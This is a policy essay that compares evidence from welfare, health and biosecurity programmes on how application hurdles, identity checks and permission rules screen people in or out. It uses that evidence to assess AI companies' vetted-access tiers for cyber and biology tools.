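A hurdle can also keep out the wrong people even when nobody makes a mistake. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own framework gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort rather than time. People with little education may find a complicated form much harder than others do, and may be right to think it is too much for them.

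### Four applicants and an attacker's arithmetic

The table applies the rule to four people considering a trusted tier for hacking work, using invented figures. The benefit is each person's own gain in dollars, and the cost includes the value of their time.

| Applicant | Benefit (b) | Expected chance (p) | p × b | Cost (c) | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester at a security firm | $10,000 | 90% | $9,000 | $400 | Yes |
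| Volunteer who maintains widely used software | $600 | 50% | $300 | $400 | No |
| Curious hobbyist | $100 | 50% | $50 | $400 | No |
| Attacker with a false identity | $60,000 | 20% | $12,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

The hurdle rightly screens out the hobbyist, who loses little by not applying, but it also screens out the volunteer, partly because the rule includes only the applicant's own gain. Thousands of companies may run the volunteer's software and would benefit if he found a flaw in it, but he doesn't earn anything from that. He may also underestimate his chance of approval. If the AI company approves 90% of people like him, his expected benefit is $540, and he should apply.

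The attacker applies because extortion pays well. A longer form would not help, because the tester would give up once the extra work cost more than $8,600, and the attacker only once it cost more than $10,000. The same problem applies to any extra effort that is the same for everyone.

A better check could stop the attacker without affecting the tester. If it cut his chance of approval from 20% to 3%, his expected gain would fall to $1,800, less than the $2,000 he would spend on the attempt. The company could also make the attempt more expensive for impostors, for instance by asking for evidence that is easy for a genuine tester to produce but expensive to forge.

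Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory of ordeals suits welfare better than hacking. An ordeal works when impostors have less to gain than the intended recipients or find it more burdensome. A criminal may have far more to gain than an honest defender, and plenty of time for paperwork. A hurdle that requires only effort then favors determined applicants, including attackers.

### Applying for aid in Indonesia

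The Indonesian government runs a programme that pays very poor families an average of $130 a year for up to six years. It cannot easily observe how much a family consumes, so it asks about 30 questions on things like the roof of the house and whether the family owns a motorbike. In *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials listed households likely to qualify and interviewed them at home, as usual. In the other, families had to travel to a registration site and apply. Both groups faced the same test of their possessions. The researchers had surveyed 3,998 households beforehand, so they knew which of them were poor.

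Poorer families were much more likely to apply. Among households at the 5th percentile of consumption, 61% applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the aid in villages that required applications, compared with 7% in the other villages. In the richer half, none of whom should have qualified, 1% received it in villages that required applications and 2.5% in the others.

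Requiring families to apply more than doubled the poorest families' chance of getting aid, because the officials' lists had missed many of them. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a test of every household, which would be too expensive in practice. Recipients were still poorer on average under the application system than they would have been under this universal test, but applications probably left out more of the very poor. Even in the villages where the application requirement worked well, about 39% of the poorest households did not apply, and 84% of this poorest group received nothing.

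The sorting came mostly from differences in p, the chance of passing the test. A household in the middle of the distribution had a 3.6% chance, which made its expected payment about $28 over six years. Some of the poorest had a chance of around 40%, for an expected payment of more than $300. Families did not know these figures, but they had heard at local meetings that the programme was for the very poor and had been given examples of the questions, so better-off families could guess that they would probably fail.

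Travel and waiting cost the average household only about $1.70, which seems too little to deter anyone when $28 was at stake. To explain why so many stayed away, the researchers had to add to their model an unobserved cost averaging about $8, which might be psychological. The model also assumed that families give less weight to money they will receive later. The visible cost of applying can evidently be a small part of the total cost.

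Alatas and colleagues also varied the distance to the registration site. Moving the site from about 1.8 kilometres away to 0.3 raised the share of households that applied by 5.8 percentage points but did not detectably change the mix of rich and poor. The estimate is imprecise, but any effect on that mix was probably much smaller than the effect of requiring an application at all.

The theory offers two possible reasons. Wealthier people may take a bus where poorer people walk, so an extra kilometre can be a greater burden for the poor. An added burden also deters only people who are already close to giving up. If as large a share of the poor as of the rich are near that point, the burden shrinks both groups without raising the proportion of applicants who are poor.

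The experiment also suggests a drawback to publishing exact criteria. In the researchers' model, about half of households understood which possessions counted in the test. A richer family that owned few of those possessions would know it could pass. Families who knew only that poorer people were more likely to pass sorted themselves by wealth more accurately. An AI company faces a similar choice about how much to publish. A detailed list of accepted evidence can encourage an honest volunteer who expects rejection, but an impostor can also use it to learn what to forge.

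### Vouchers and prices in Kenya

Two Kenyan trials tested hurdles that involved no approval decision. Everyone in the trials qualified, so p was effectively 1, and only the cost and benefit could affect who cleared the hurdles.

In *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism*, Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) studied a chlorine solution that makes drinking water safe. Many families who accept it free never use it, partly because of the taste. According to J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, the researchers recruited 1,118 parents of young children at four clinics and randomly assigned them to three offers. One group received free chlorine, some immediately and the rest delivered later. A second got 12 free vouchers, one for each month, to redeem at a shop or clinic. The third could buy bottles at half price,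 about $0.15 each. Three to five months later, the researchers tested the water in the parents' homes.

| Offer | Share of households that took it up | Share with chlorine in their water |
|---|---|---|
| Free supply | Nearly all | 33.9% |
| Monthly vouchers | 85% redeemed at least one | 32.9% |
| Half price | 52% bought a bottle | 12.4% |

Families redeemed only 40% of the vouchers, so the programme gave out 60 percentage points less chlorine, but the share of households using it fell by just one point. According to IFPRI's *Free vouchers provide an efficient means to target disease prevention technology*, written by one of the researchers, the vouchers screened out 88% of those who would have accepted free chlorine without using it. Poorer households were also more likely to redeem the vouchers. Charging for chlorine instead favoured richer households, who were more likely to buy it.

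A later trial in Malawi, by Dupas, Nhlema and colleagues, suggests that the result was not limited to Kenya or to the first few months. *Expanding Access to Clean Water for the Rural Poor* reports that monthly coupons led to lasting improvements in water treatment and child health over 18 months. The coupons also targeted chlorine better than home delivery by community health workers. The paper also reports that people who did not use free chlorine mostly had a protected water source or disliked the taste, so many of those who skipped the coupon probably had a sensible reason.

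The second Kenyan trial tested charging for bed nets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Supporters of charging argued that people who paid would value the nets and hang them up. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, randomly assigned 16 prenatal clinics to give nets away or sell them for about $0.15, $0.30 or $0.60. Four more clinics were a comparison group. Even the highest price covered only a tenth of a net's cost.

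Almost every woman took a free net. At $0.60, the share who took one was about 60 percentage points lower. Of the 226 women the researchers later found with nets at home, 62% said they were using them, with no clear relation to price. The programme's nets protected 65% of all pregnant women at the free clinics and 15% at the most expensive ones.

Charging for nets did not direct them to the women in greatest need either. Buyers were no more likely than other patients to be anaemic, a common sign of malaria in pregnancy. Cohen and Dupas also tested whether paying more makes people use a net more, by giving some buyers a surprise discount after they had put down their money. They found no such effect. Few women bought nets at the highest price, so the trial could have missed a modest difference in use, but any such difference was too small to make up for the lost sales.

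Because the nets were well known and valuable, Cohen and Dupas suspect that the women lacked cash or savings. If so, the price mainly screened out women who didn't have enough money with them. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* credits this trial and similar ones with helping persuade policymakers to lower fees for preventive health products.

### Forms in the United States

Two American studies of help with applications seem at first to contradict each other. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran an experiment with about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania. All were on Medicaid, so they probably qualified for food stamps, but they were not receiving them. Food stamps are worth about $1,500 a year to an older household, or 15% of its income.

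A third of the people received no special contact. Another third got a letter and a reminder postcard stating that they probably qualified and giving a number to call. The rest got almost the same letter, but the number connected them to a charity whose staff helped them fill in the form and collect documents. After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received only information and 18% of those who were also offered help.

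The additional people who enrolled were less needy than those who enrolled without any contact. They qualified for smaller payments, were healthier and were more likely to speak English as their first language. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory, since lowering the hurdle let in people with less to gain. But only about 30% of those who received a letter called the number, and those who did not call were needier than those who did. The letters could not help people who did not open them, so the experiment does not show whether another kind of help would have reached the neediest.

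The results also support part of the behavioural reply. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found signs that people underestimated what they would gain from applying, and that needier people underestimated it more. Leaving out the reminder postcard reduced the effect of the information by about a fifth, which suggests that some people had not paid attention or had forgotten.

Deshpande and Li studied 118 closures of local Social Security offices, whose staff help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide whether an applicant is disabled enough to qualify. They compared the areas around each closed office with areas whose office closed several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%.

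Deshpande and Li measure targeting by the share of applicants who are approved. After a closure, new recipients fell by 16% and applications by 10%, so that share fell to about 93% of its previous level. A typical postcode area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 new recipients per quarter, so roughly four in five of the missing applicants would have been approved, compared with about half of applicants in general. Part of the fall in recipients could also have come from people who still applied but sent in weaker files without help, but in either case people who met the government's standard went without.

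The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Longer journeys explained only 4% of the fall in applications. More than half came from congestion at the remaining offices, although the average wait there grew by less than five minutes and processing took about three days longer. The rest came from other difficulties of switching offices.

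Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society more than five times what they saved. That estimate depends on accepting the government's standard of disability. If only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closures did more good than harm, because most of the people they drove away had less severe disabilities.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure targeting differently. In Pennsylvania, about 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups, so by Deshpande and Li's measure the letters and help did not worsen targeting. The extra applicants were as likely to be eligible as the others but had less need. Eligibility and need would be separate questions for an AI company too. A high approval rate among new applicants would suggest that they are legitimate, but it would not show whether the hospital with the weakest defences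 was among them.

### Why the results differ

The size of a hurdle matters, but its apparent size is a poor guide to whom it will screen out. In Indonesia, a cost of under $2 kept away many people who had little chance of a payment worth hundreds of dollars. In the American disability programme, slightly longer waits discouraged people with far more at stake. The difference is partly due to what else applicants had to do. Registering in an Indonesian village involved a trip and an interview, while a disability claim requires medical records and detailed forms, which the local office had been helping people with.

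The effect of a hurdle also depends on who finds it hardest to clear. Poor families could manage the trip that a chlorine voucher required, but women without cash struggled to pay for a bed net, and the disability forms were hardest for people with little education. Much of the burden of AI gates falls on organisations that lack administrative staff, such as the small water company described earlier. A bank with a compliance department would find the application easier, though it may well need the tool less.

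The chlorine vouchers worked unusually well because redeeming one resembles using the product. A parent who won't walk to a shop once a month probably won't treat the family's water every day either. Filling in a disability form has little to do with being disabled, and some disabilities make it harder. Among the AI schemes, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects is most like the voucher. A maintainer has to supply a test environment that the scan needs, and someone who cannot supply one might struggle to act on the results. Filling in the 13 boxes of OpenAI's biodefence application is less like daily laboratory work, and it may favour people who are good at writing grant proposals.

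Even a well-designed hurdle of this kind would achieve less for AI access than it did for chlorine. Each unused bottle wasted money that could have bought chlorine for another family. An unused AI account wastes little beyond some of the reviewer's time, though it also gives thieves one more login to steal. A test of commitment would also let through the person a company most needs to keep out, because he intends to use the tool every day.

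## What happens when people must prove who they are or what they do?

A determined attacker will fill in a long form, but he may not be able to prove that he is a defender. A company can ask applicants to prove their identity, for instance with a passport, or their eligibility, meaning that they meet a stated condition such as holding a university post or having a business registration at least a year old. It can also ask about their purpose, but no document records an intention, so the company has to infer it from a project description, an employer's word or a clean record.

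Proving one of these does not prove the others. A criminal can hold a genuine passport, and the user at a military research institute who wanted a more transmissible virus had a real affiliation. The AI schemes mostly cover all three at once, so it is hard to tell which requirement keeps people out. Programmes outside AI have often relied mainly on one, and some have published the results.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

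India's largest social protection programme sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches them because shopkeepers can record false sales, or give families less than they are due, and sell the grain they keep. To reduce this loss, called leakage, the state of Jharkhand began to require a fingerprint from a household member at each purchase. A machine in the shop compared the print with the records of Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. This worked only if the household had linked an Aadhaar number to its ration card.

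*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies a state that introduced fingerprint machines across its sub-districts in a random order. It compares places that had the machines with similar places that did not yet have them. The fingerprint check by itself did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before but had slightly more trouble getting it. Households that had not linked an ID received about 10% less.

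The check probably failed to reduce leakage because it addressed the wrong kind of fraud. A fingerprint proves who came to the shop but not how much grain they received, so a shopkeeper can still give real customers less than they are owed.

Leakage did fall after a later reform, in which the state used the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left and reduced its deliveries accordingly. But families also received less, since shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain could pass the shortage on to customers. Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

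Researchers disagree about how much credit the biometric check deserves for the fall in leakage. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected that public summaries of the research wrongly suggested that an experiment had shown leakage falling after the check began. They are right that there was no such experiment. The fall came with the stock reform, which the state did not introduce at random, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 10% loss among unlinked households. This makes the case for fingerprints look worse.

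An AI company that checks passports faces a similar limit. The check stops people who use a false name, but not an attacker willing to use his own or an employee who misuses a real account. As in Jharkhand, the value of the check depends largely on how the record is used afterwards. A company that knows a customer's identity can stop an expelled user from returning under another email address, or give the police a name.

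The 10% figure does not apply to AI access, because ration customers needed a working machine at every purchase and depended on the food, while an AI user typically proves their identity once and can keep using the default tier if the check fails. But the losses probably still fall on people whose records don't match the system's requirements. The security researcher whose work email address was ineligible for OpenAI's stricter login setting had this kind of problem, which was unrelated to the researcher's honesty.

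### A selfie and a driving licence

The identity checks that AI companies use look more like those in a study by the US General Services Administration. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report how 3,991 people tried five commercial products on their own phones. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie. The software then judged whether the card was genuine, whether the faces matched and whether the selfie showed a live person.

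The researchers reviewed every attempt by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so nearly every rejection in the results was a mistake. They gave the products code names and calculated how far a group's rate could differ from the average by chance.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Groups outside the range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often (below 9.7%) |
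| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often (above 21.3%) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Four of the five products passed between 84% and 90% of genuine users, close to the 85% that the illustrative uptake chain assumed for each step. The fifth would reject more than half of a scheme's honest applicants before anyone looked at their work. A company's choice of supplier can therefore matter more than the wording of its eligibility rules.

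Finding no difference between groups is weak evidence that they are treated equally. The range expected by chance extended 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points either side of the average, depending on the product, so a fairly large gap could go unnoticed. For three of the products that passed the fairness test for skin tone, the rejection rate for people with the darkest skin was close to the upper limit of that range.

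GSA's *Equity study on remote identity proofing* in some ways makes the checks look worse than they would be in practice. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to find better light and try again. A second attempt would cut a rejection rate of 14.3% to about 2% only if failures were purely random, which is unlikely because someone with a poor camera or an expired licence will probably fail twice. GSA promised a later analysis of the causes of failure, which would show how much a retry can help.

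The study also left out everyone who gave up before trying all five products. Fatima and colleagues think these people may have been less comfortable with the technology, in which case the true rejection rates could be higher. They did not report how many impostors each product let through, which a buyer would need to know to tell whether Hedgehog was a strict check or just a bad one.

These rates can't be attributed to Persona, the company that checks IDs for OpenAI. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six suppliers that GSA named in a privacy assessment for the study, and Persona is not among them. AI companies also accept passports and other documents from many countries, whereas GSA tested cards issued by American states and territories, so foreign applicants could do better or worse.

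This study provides little evidence about reluctance to hand over an ID, which is a separate problem from failing the check, because everyone in it had agreed to send a photo of their ID to a government agency. The suppliers also had to delete the data within 24 hours. Some participants left midway for "technical or personal reasons", but the researchers did not count how many objected to sharing a document. Security researchers might be more reluctant than the average person because they know better how often companies lose such data, but this is a guess until someone compares sign-ups with and without an ID requirement.

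### Arkansas and the monthly report

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to make Medicaid depend on work. Enrollees aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on a job, training, volunteering or another approved activity, unless they were exempt, for example because of pregnancy or disability. They had to report online every month unless the state's own records showed that they met the requirement or were exempt. Anyone who failed to meet the requirement or to report for three months in a year lost their insurance. By December the state had removed nearly 17,000 people from Medicaid.

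Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states by telephone and compared their answers with those from a 2016 survey. They used other age groups and other states to estimate how coverage would have changed without the work requirement. The table gives the share of each group with Medicaid or a plan from the public insurance marketplace. They counted the two together because Arkansas used Medicaid money to buy marketplace plans.

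| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

In Arkansas, the affected age group did 10.7 points worse on coverage than other ages (−6.8 − 3.9). In the other states, the same age group did 2.7 points better (1.4 + 1.3), so the gap between Arkansas and the other states was 13.4 points. After adjusting for things like education and race, Sommers and colleagues put the loss of coverage at 13.2 points. Because the survey was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 to 23.3, but the state's own count of removals implies about 12. The researchers found no significant change in employment.

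Before the requirement began, nearly 97% of the affected group already met it or should have been exempt. In 2018, only 3.9% neither met it nor should have been exempt. Sommers and colleagues estimate that Arkansas had about 140,000 low-income adults of that age, so around 5,500 of them fell short of the rule. The state removed 17,000 people. Even if that included all 5,500, more than 11,000 of the people removed would have been eligible.

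That calculation relies on what people told interviewers, and some may have exaggerated how much they worked. Only 14% of those contacted completed the survey. But for all the removals to have been correct, about 12% of people would have had to fall short of the requirement, three times the share in the survey. Misreporting on that scale seems unlikely, especially since the share was similar in the other states, where nobody's insurance depended on the answer.

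Many people never reported. A third of those with coverage in the affected age group had heard nothing about the rule, and 44% of the target population were unsure whether it applied to them. Only about half of the people whom the state had told to report did so regularly. Of the rest, 40% said they did not report because they did not meet the requirement, but the other answers from all 22 of these people showed that they did. Another 32% had no internet access, and 18% found the process confusing. The percentages for these reasons are rough because they come from a few dozen people, but better software would not stop eligible people from wrongly ruling themselves out.

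Arkansas had tried to limit the burden by using existing records to confirm work or disability for two thirds of enrollees, who then had nothing to report. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), a follow-up to the survey, reports that 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge halted the policy in spring 2019.

### Nebraska tries again

In May 2026 Nebraska became the first state to enforce a similar requirement under a new federal law, and it had better data. According to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*, the state could use databases to confirm that eight in ten enrollees met the rules, but 533 adults, or 7% of those due for renewal, still lost coverage. In 92% of these cases the reason was paperwork or procedure, not a finding that the person had failed to meet the rules.

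TechTarget's *Neb. Medicaid work requirements yield 7% coverage losses* reports 7,280 renewals. If the eight in ten figure applies to these renewals, roughly 1,460 people had to supply the evidence themselves, and more than a third of those lost their coverage. Nebraska asked for little evidence. When its databases could not confirm that people qualified, it sent them a form on which they could declare that they did, and gave them 30 days to respond. From January 2028, states will have to ask for formal proof.

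Some people may ignore a form because they know they don't qualify, so the 92% is not an error rate. Nebraska's health department calls the introduction very successful, and its interim Medicaid director attributes the paperwork cases to the many ways in which people can qualify. But some of the exclusions look plainly wrong. WXXI News' *He was diagnosed with cancer* (2026) describes Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with kidney cancer and lung disease who could barely walk. A hospital told him he was uninsured, and a call centre said he had not met his work requirement, although the rules exempt people with disabling medical conditions. He cancelled a scan and other tests, and missed a month's chance to see a specialist.

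Documents from Nebraska's health department list $8.2 million in contractor costs for the state's Medicaid work requirement and other changes to the program, such as more frequent checks. That is about $117 for each of the roughly 70,000 people subject to the requirement, although part of the money went to the other changes.

The closest parallel in AI is a change of rules for existing members. OpenAI's deadline for physical security keys and Anthropic's December 15 login requirements both apply to users who have already shown that they qualify and must now do something more. A member who misses an email could lose access, much as people in Nebraska lost their insurance because they missed a letter. Anthropic also requires organisations to replace their API keys every seven days, which is more frequent than Arkansas's monthly report, though software can replace the keys.

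A security team is far better equipped for this than most Medicaid enrollees. It has internet access, its members deal with forms and credentials at work, and a firm that tests other companies' defences probably already keeps most of the required documents. Losses of 12 points are therefore unlikely among such firms.

However, skilled people can still lack time. In a two-person team, whoever reads the notice about new login rules is also repairing the servers, and may think the rule applies to somebody else. Skilled people can also make the same mistake as the 22 people in Arkansas. A volunteer programmer who assumes that "critical infrastructure defender" means a power company will not apply, even if power companies run his code.

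### Permission to work with anthrax

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbes. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, so he faxed it false details on forged letterhead that made his home look like one. The supplier's check on his affiliation missed the deception, and staff became suspicious only after the vials had shipped, when Harris rang to complain that they were late and described the experiments he had in mind. The police found the vials unopened in his car. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules on dangerous pathogens to this case.

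Congress tightened the rules on select agents, a list of pathogens and toxins, after the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. Laboratories that hold select agents must register with the government. They may give access only to people they judge to have a legitimate need, and must submit those people's names and fingerprints for a background check. Anyone who possesses a select agent without a peaceful purpose can be sentenced to ten years in prison. The government relies on an employer's word, a clean record and the threat of punishment to establish that a person's purpose is good, much as OpenAI relies on an institution's attestations and a contract in its biology schemes.

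In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how these laws affected research. They compared the number of papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002 with the number on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. Morse gives the number of papers per $1 million of research funding.

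| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, research costs rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

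Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on both pathogens rose after the attacks, and when funding grows faster than laboratories can turn it into papers, the number of papers per dollar falls regardless of the rules. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* nevertheless attributes the loss of efficiency to the laws. Morse disagrees because the comparison did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. His objections are sound, although he has some stake in defending the select agent programme, since he worked for the agency that helps to run it and co-chaired the committee that designed its first rules.

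Scientists published many more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola after the rules began, and more institutions took part. New researchers entered the field, but many did not stay, and some of those who left may have been students who had finished their degrees. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed said that their partnerships had survived but that working together had become slower, and nearly all of them complained about paperwork. A field with plenty of money can evidently cope with demanding access rules, but a volunteer software project doesn't have that kind of budget.

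Surveys of the researchers point the same way. In 2004 and 2005, more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. A few prominent scientists said publicly that they would give up the work rather than comply. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. This is some of the best available evidence on how professionals feel about vetting, and it suggests that many accept being checked when they believe the danger is real. It probably overstates their acceptance, since those who objected most may have left the field before they could be surveyed.

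The harm these rules prevented is harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. The spores in the anthrax letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, where a check on outsiders would have made no difference. Many select agents also occur in nature, so a person with some training could collect them without approval. Open-weight models weaken access checks on AI in a similar way, because an attacker who can download a capable enough model never has to state a purpose.

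The rise in cost is a poor guide to AI, because much of what pathogen laboratories pay for is physical, such as alarms, locked storage and sample inventories, while an AI company can keep its model on its own servers. The more useful lesson is that uniform rules can hinder legitimate work. The government at first applied the same controls to every select agent, which made legitimate work on the milder ones needlessly difficult. After a presidential order in 2010, it chose 13 agents for extra security. AI companies have started with tiers, so they avoid that mistake as long as they put ordinary defensive work in the right tier.

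### Waiting for genomic data

Scientists who want other people's genomic data often have to describe their project and wait for approval, because the data could reveal a patient's identity. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes what this involved for Treehouse, a childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Treehouse compares a child's tumour with thousands of others, nearly all from public repositories.

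A straightforward application for data took two to three months, and a complicated one up to six. Once the team had identified the data it wanted, getting permission and preparing the files took five to six months on average, so getting permission accounted for perhaps half of that time. Some of the wait for permission was due to the university, whose lawyers had to review the agreements, rather than the data holders. One Canadian request took more than six months and needed approval from the country's finance ministry.

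Applicants also had to commit to a dataset before they could see it. Treehouse once waited a few months for a dataset that a paper's author had recommended, then found that it contained the wrong kind of data. The right dataset was mislabeled, and Treehouse had to apply for it separately. Between June 2016 and August 2018, the team spent about 350 hours on more than 166 samples that turned out to be unusable.

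The work continued after approval. Most agreements lasted a year, each with its own renewal date, and the team had to report its progress when asking for renewal. Some agreements also required a list of everyone who handled the data, updated within 30 days of any change. Learned and colleagues conclude that the process puts small, poorly funded projects at a disadvantage. Treehouse had staff who had been through the process many times, so a newcomer would presumably be slower.

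One team's experience cannot show how many scientists never applied. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data from participants* reports that researchers use controlled databases less often than open ones, which is consistent with the permission requirement deterring them. But the two kinds of database also differ in what they contain, so the comparison does not isolate the requirement's effect. The Treehouse figures are from 2019, and repositories may have become faster or stricter since then.

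University laboratories that apply for AI biology tools are likely to deal with the same legal offices, and Lavinda's 18 days without an answer would be a normal start by Treehouse's standards. Controls on patient data, however, exist to protect privacy, so they involve consent agreements and foreign privacy law that an AI company can mostly ignore. A company with one application form can also decide far faster than a dozen repositories that each have their own contract. Anthropic, for example, has a two-day target for its lowest cyber tier.

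When access is delayed, the harm may be greater for AI than for tumour samples, which are about as useful in six months as they are today. People defending against hackers benefit most if they get access to a model before comparable open-weight models appear, which was part of OpenAI's reason for starting its scheme. A hospital's security team that spent six months getting through a university's lawyers and a company's review could be approved after attackers already had comparable models.

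## What happened when restrictions on medicines were lifted?

Drug regulators have a problem much like the AI companies'. Some medicines help many people but can do serious harm, so regulators require training, registration or monitoring before anyone may prescribe, sell or take them. Regulators sometimes lift these requirements later, which lets researchers compare how many people used the medicine and how many were harmed before and after the change.

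Eligible people lost benefits when Arkansas and Jharkhand added checks. Removing a check may not bring people in, though, because something else may also be keeping them away.

### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is a mild opioid that eases cravings and withdrawal in people addicted to heroin, fentanyl or painkillers, and it reduces overdose deaths. Only about one in four Americans with an opioid addiction receives any medication for it.

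A law from 2000 required clinicians to get a special federal permission, the X-waiver, to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. The training took eight hours, or 24 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and each clinician could treat at most 30 patients at first, according to *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver. In April 2021 the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating up to 30 patients. Congress then abolished the waiver in a law signed on December 29, 2022, and the Drug Enforcement Administration confirmed the change two weeks later, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2023) reports.

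Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues used a database of filled prescriptions to see what happened over the following year. The table draws on the University of Michigan's *It’s easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* and a report in the Dayton Daily News.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians prescribing buprenorphine | About 42,100 | 53,600 | +27% |
| People filling prescriptions | About 828,000 | 845,000 | +2% |
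| People starting treatment in December | 46,500 | 48,200 | +4% |

The waiver had evidently kept some clinicians from prescribing, but the new prescribers treated few people. The number of patients rose by about 1.4 for each additional prescriber, compared with an average of about 20 patients per prescriber at the end of 2022.

Later data show the same pattern. *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments* (Guy, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average urban prescriber treated 41 people with the drug in 2022 and 26 in 2025. The busiest tenth of urban prescribers wrote 75% of prescriptions in 2022 and 85% in 2025. The number of prescriptions per person fell over those years, but each prescription lasted longer. Multiplying the number of prescriptions by their length gives the total days of treatment supplied, which rose by about 2% per person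 in urban counties and fell by about 4% in rural ones. The number of prescribers per person grew by more than 70% in both.

One result conflicts with this. AAPP's *Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing* describes a large study of health records in which newly diagnosed patients were 14% more likely to start buprenorphine in 2023–24, after the waiver ended, than in 2021–22. Buprenorphine use was already growing before the waiver ended, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

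The timing could also have hidden a benefit, because Medicaid pays for more buprenorphine than any other insurer, and in 2023 states resumed the eligibility reviews they had suspended during the pandemic. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes two studies of this period by a Rutgers-led team. The number of patients grew until December 2022, then stalled and even dipped. Between 2018 and 2024, prescribing rose by 27.3% in states that expanded Medicaid during those years and fell by 2.1% in states that never expanded it. Perhaps more people would have started treatment in 2023 if fewer had lost their insurance.

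But insurance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2021 change also had little effect, and Medicaid was not removing people then. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* followed communities in four states until May 2022. In Massachusetts, the number of patients ended 1.7% higher than the earlier trend predicted, while in Kentucky, New York and Ohio it was no higher than predicted.

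### What still kept patients away

Many clinicians who had the waiver to prescribe buprenorphine had not used it. *Characteristics and Prescribing Patterns of Clinicians Waivered to Prescribe Buprenorphine* (Jones, Olsen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,736 of them in early 2022. Of those who had trained before the 2021 exemption, 36% had not prescribed buprenorphine since getting the waiver, compared with 44% of those who used the exemption.

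In the exempted group, 61% gave the training as a reason for not having applied earlier. The training was a barrier to getting the waiver, but many of the clinicians it had put off did not use the waiver once they had it. The exempted group had held the waiver for only three to eight months, which explains part of the difference from the other group, and 40% of them worked in emergency or urgent care, where a doctor may see a patient only once. Only about one in five clinicians answered the survey, so the true shares could be quite different.

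The most common reason for not prescribing was a lack of patient demand, given by 59% of the non-prescribers in the exempted group. This is odd, because three quarters of people with the condition go without medication. Stigma could explain some of the low demand, since patients may not raise their addiction with a doctor they expect to judge them. Chua told the Dayton Daily News that some patients believe they cannot truly recover while taking an opioid, and the drug can also trigger withdrawal in people who have been using fentanyl.

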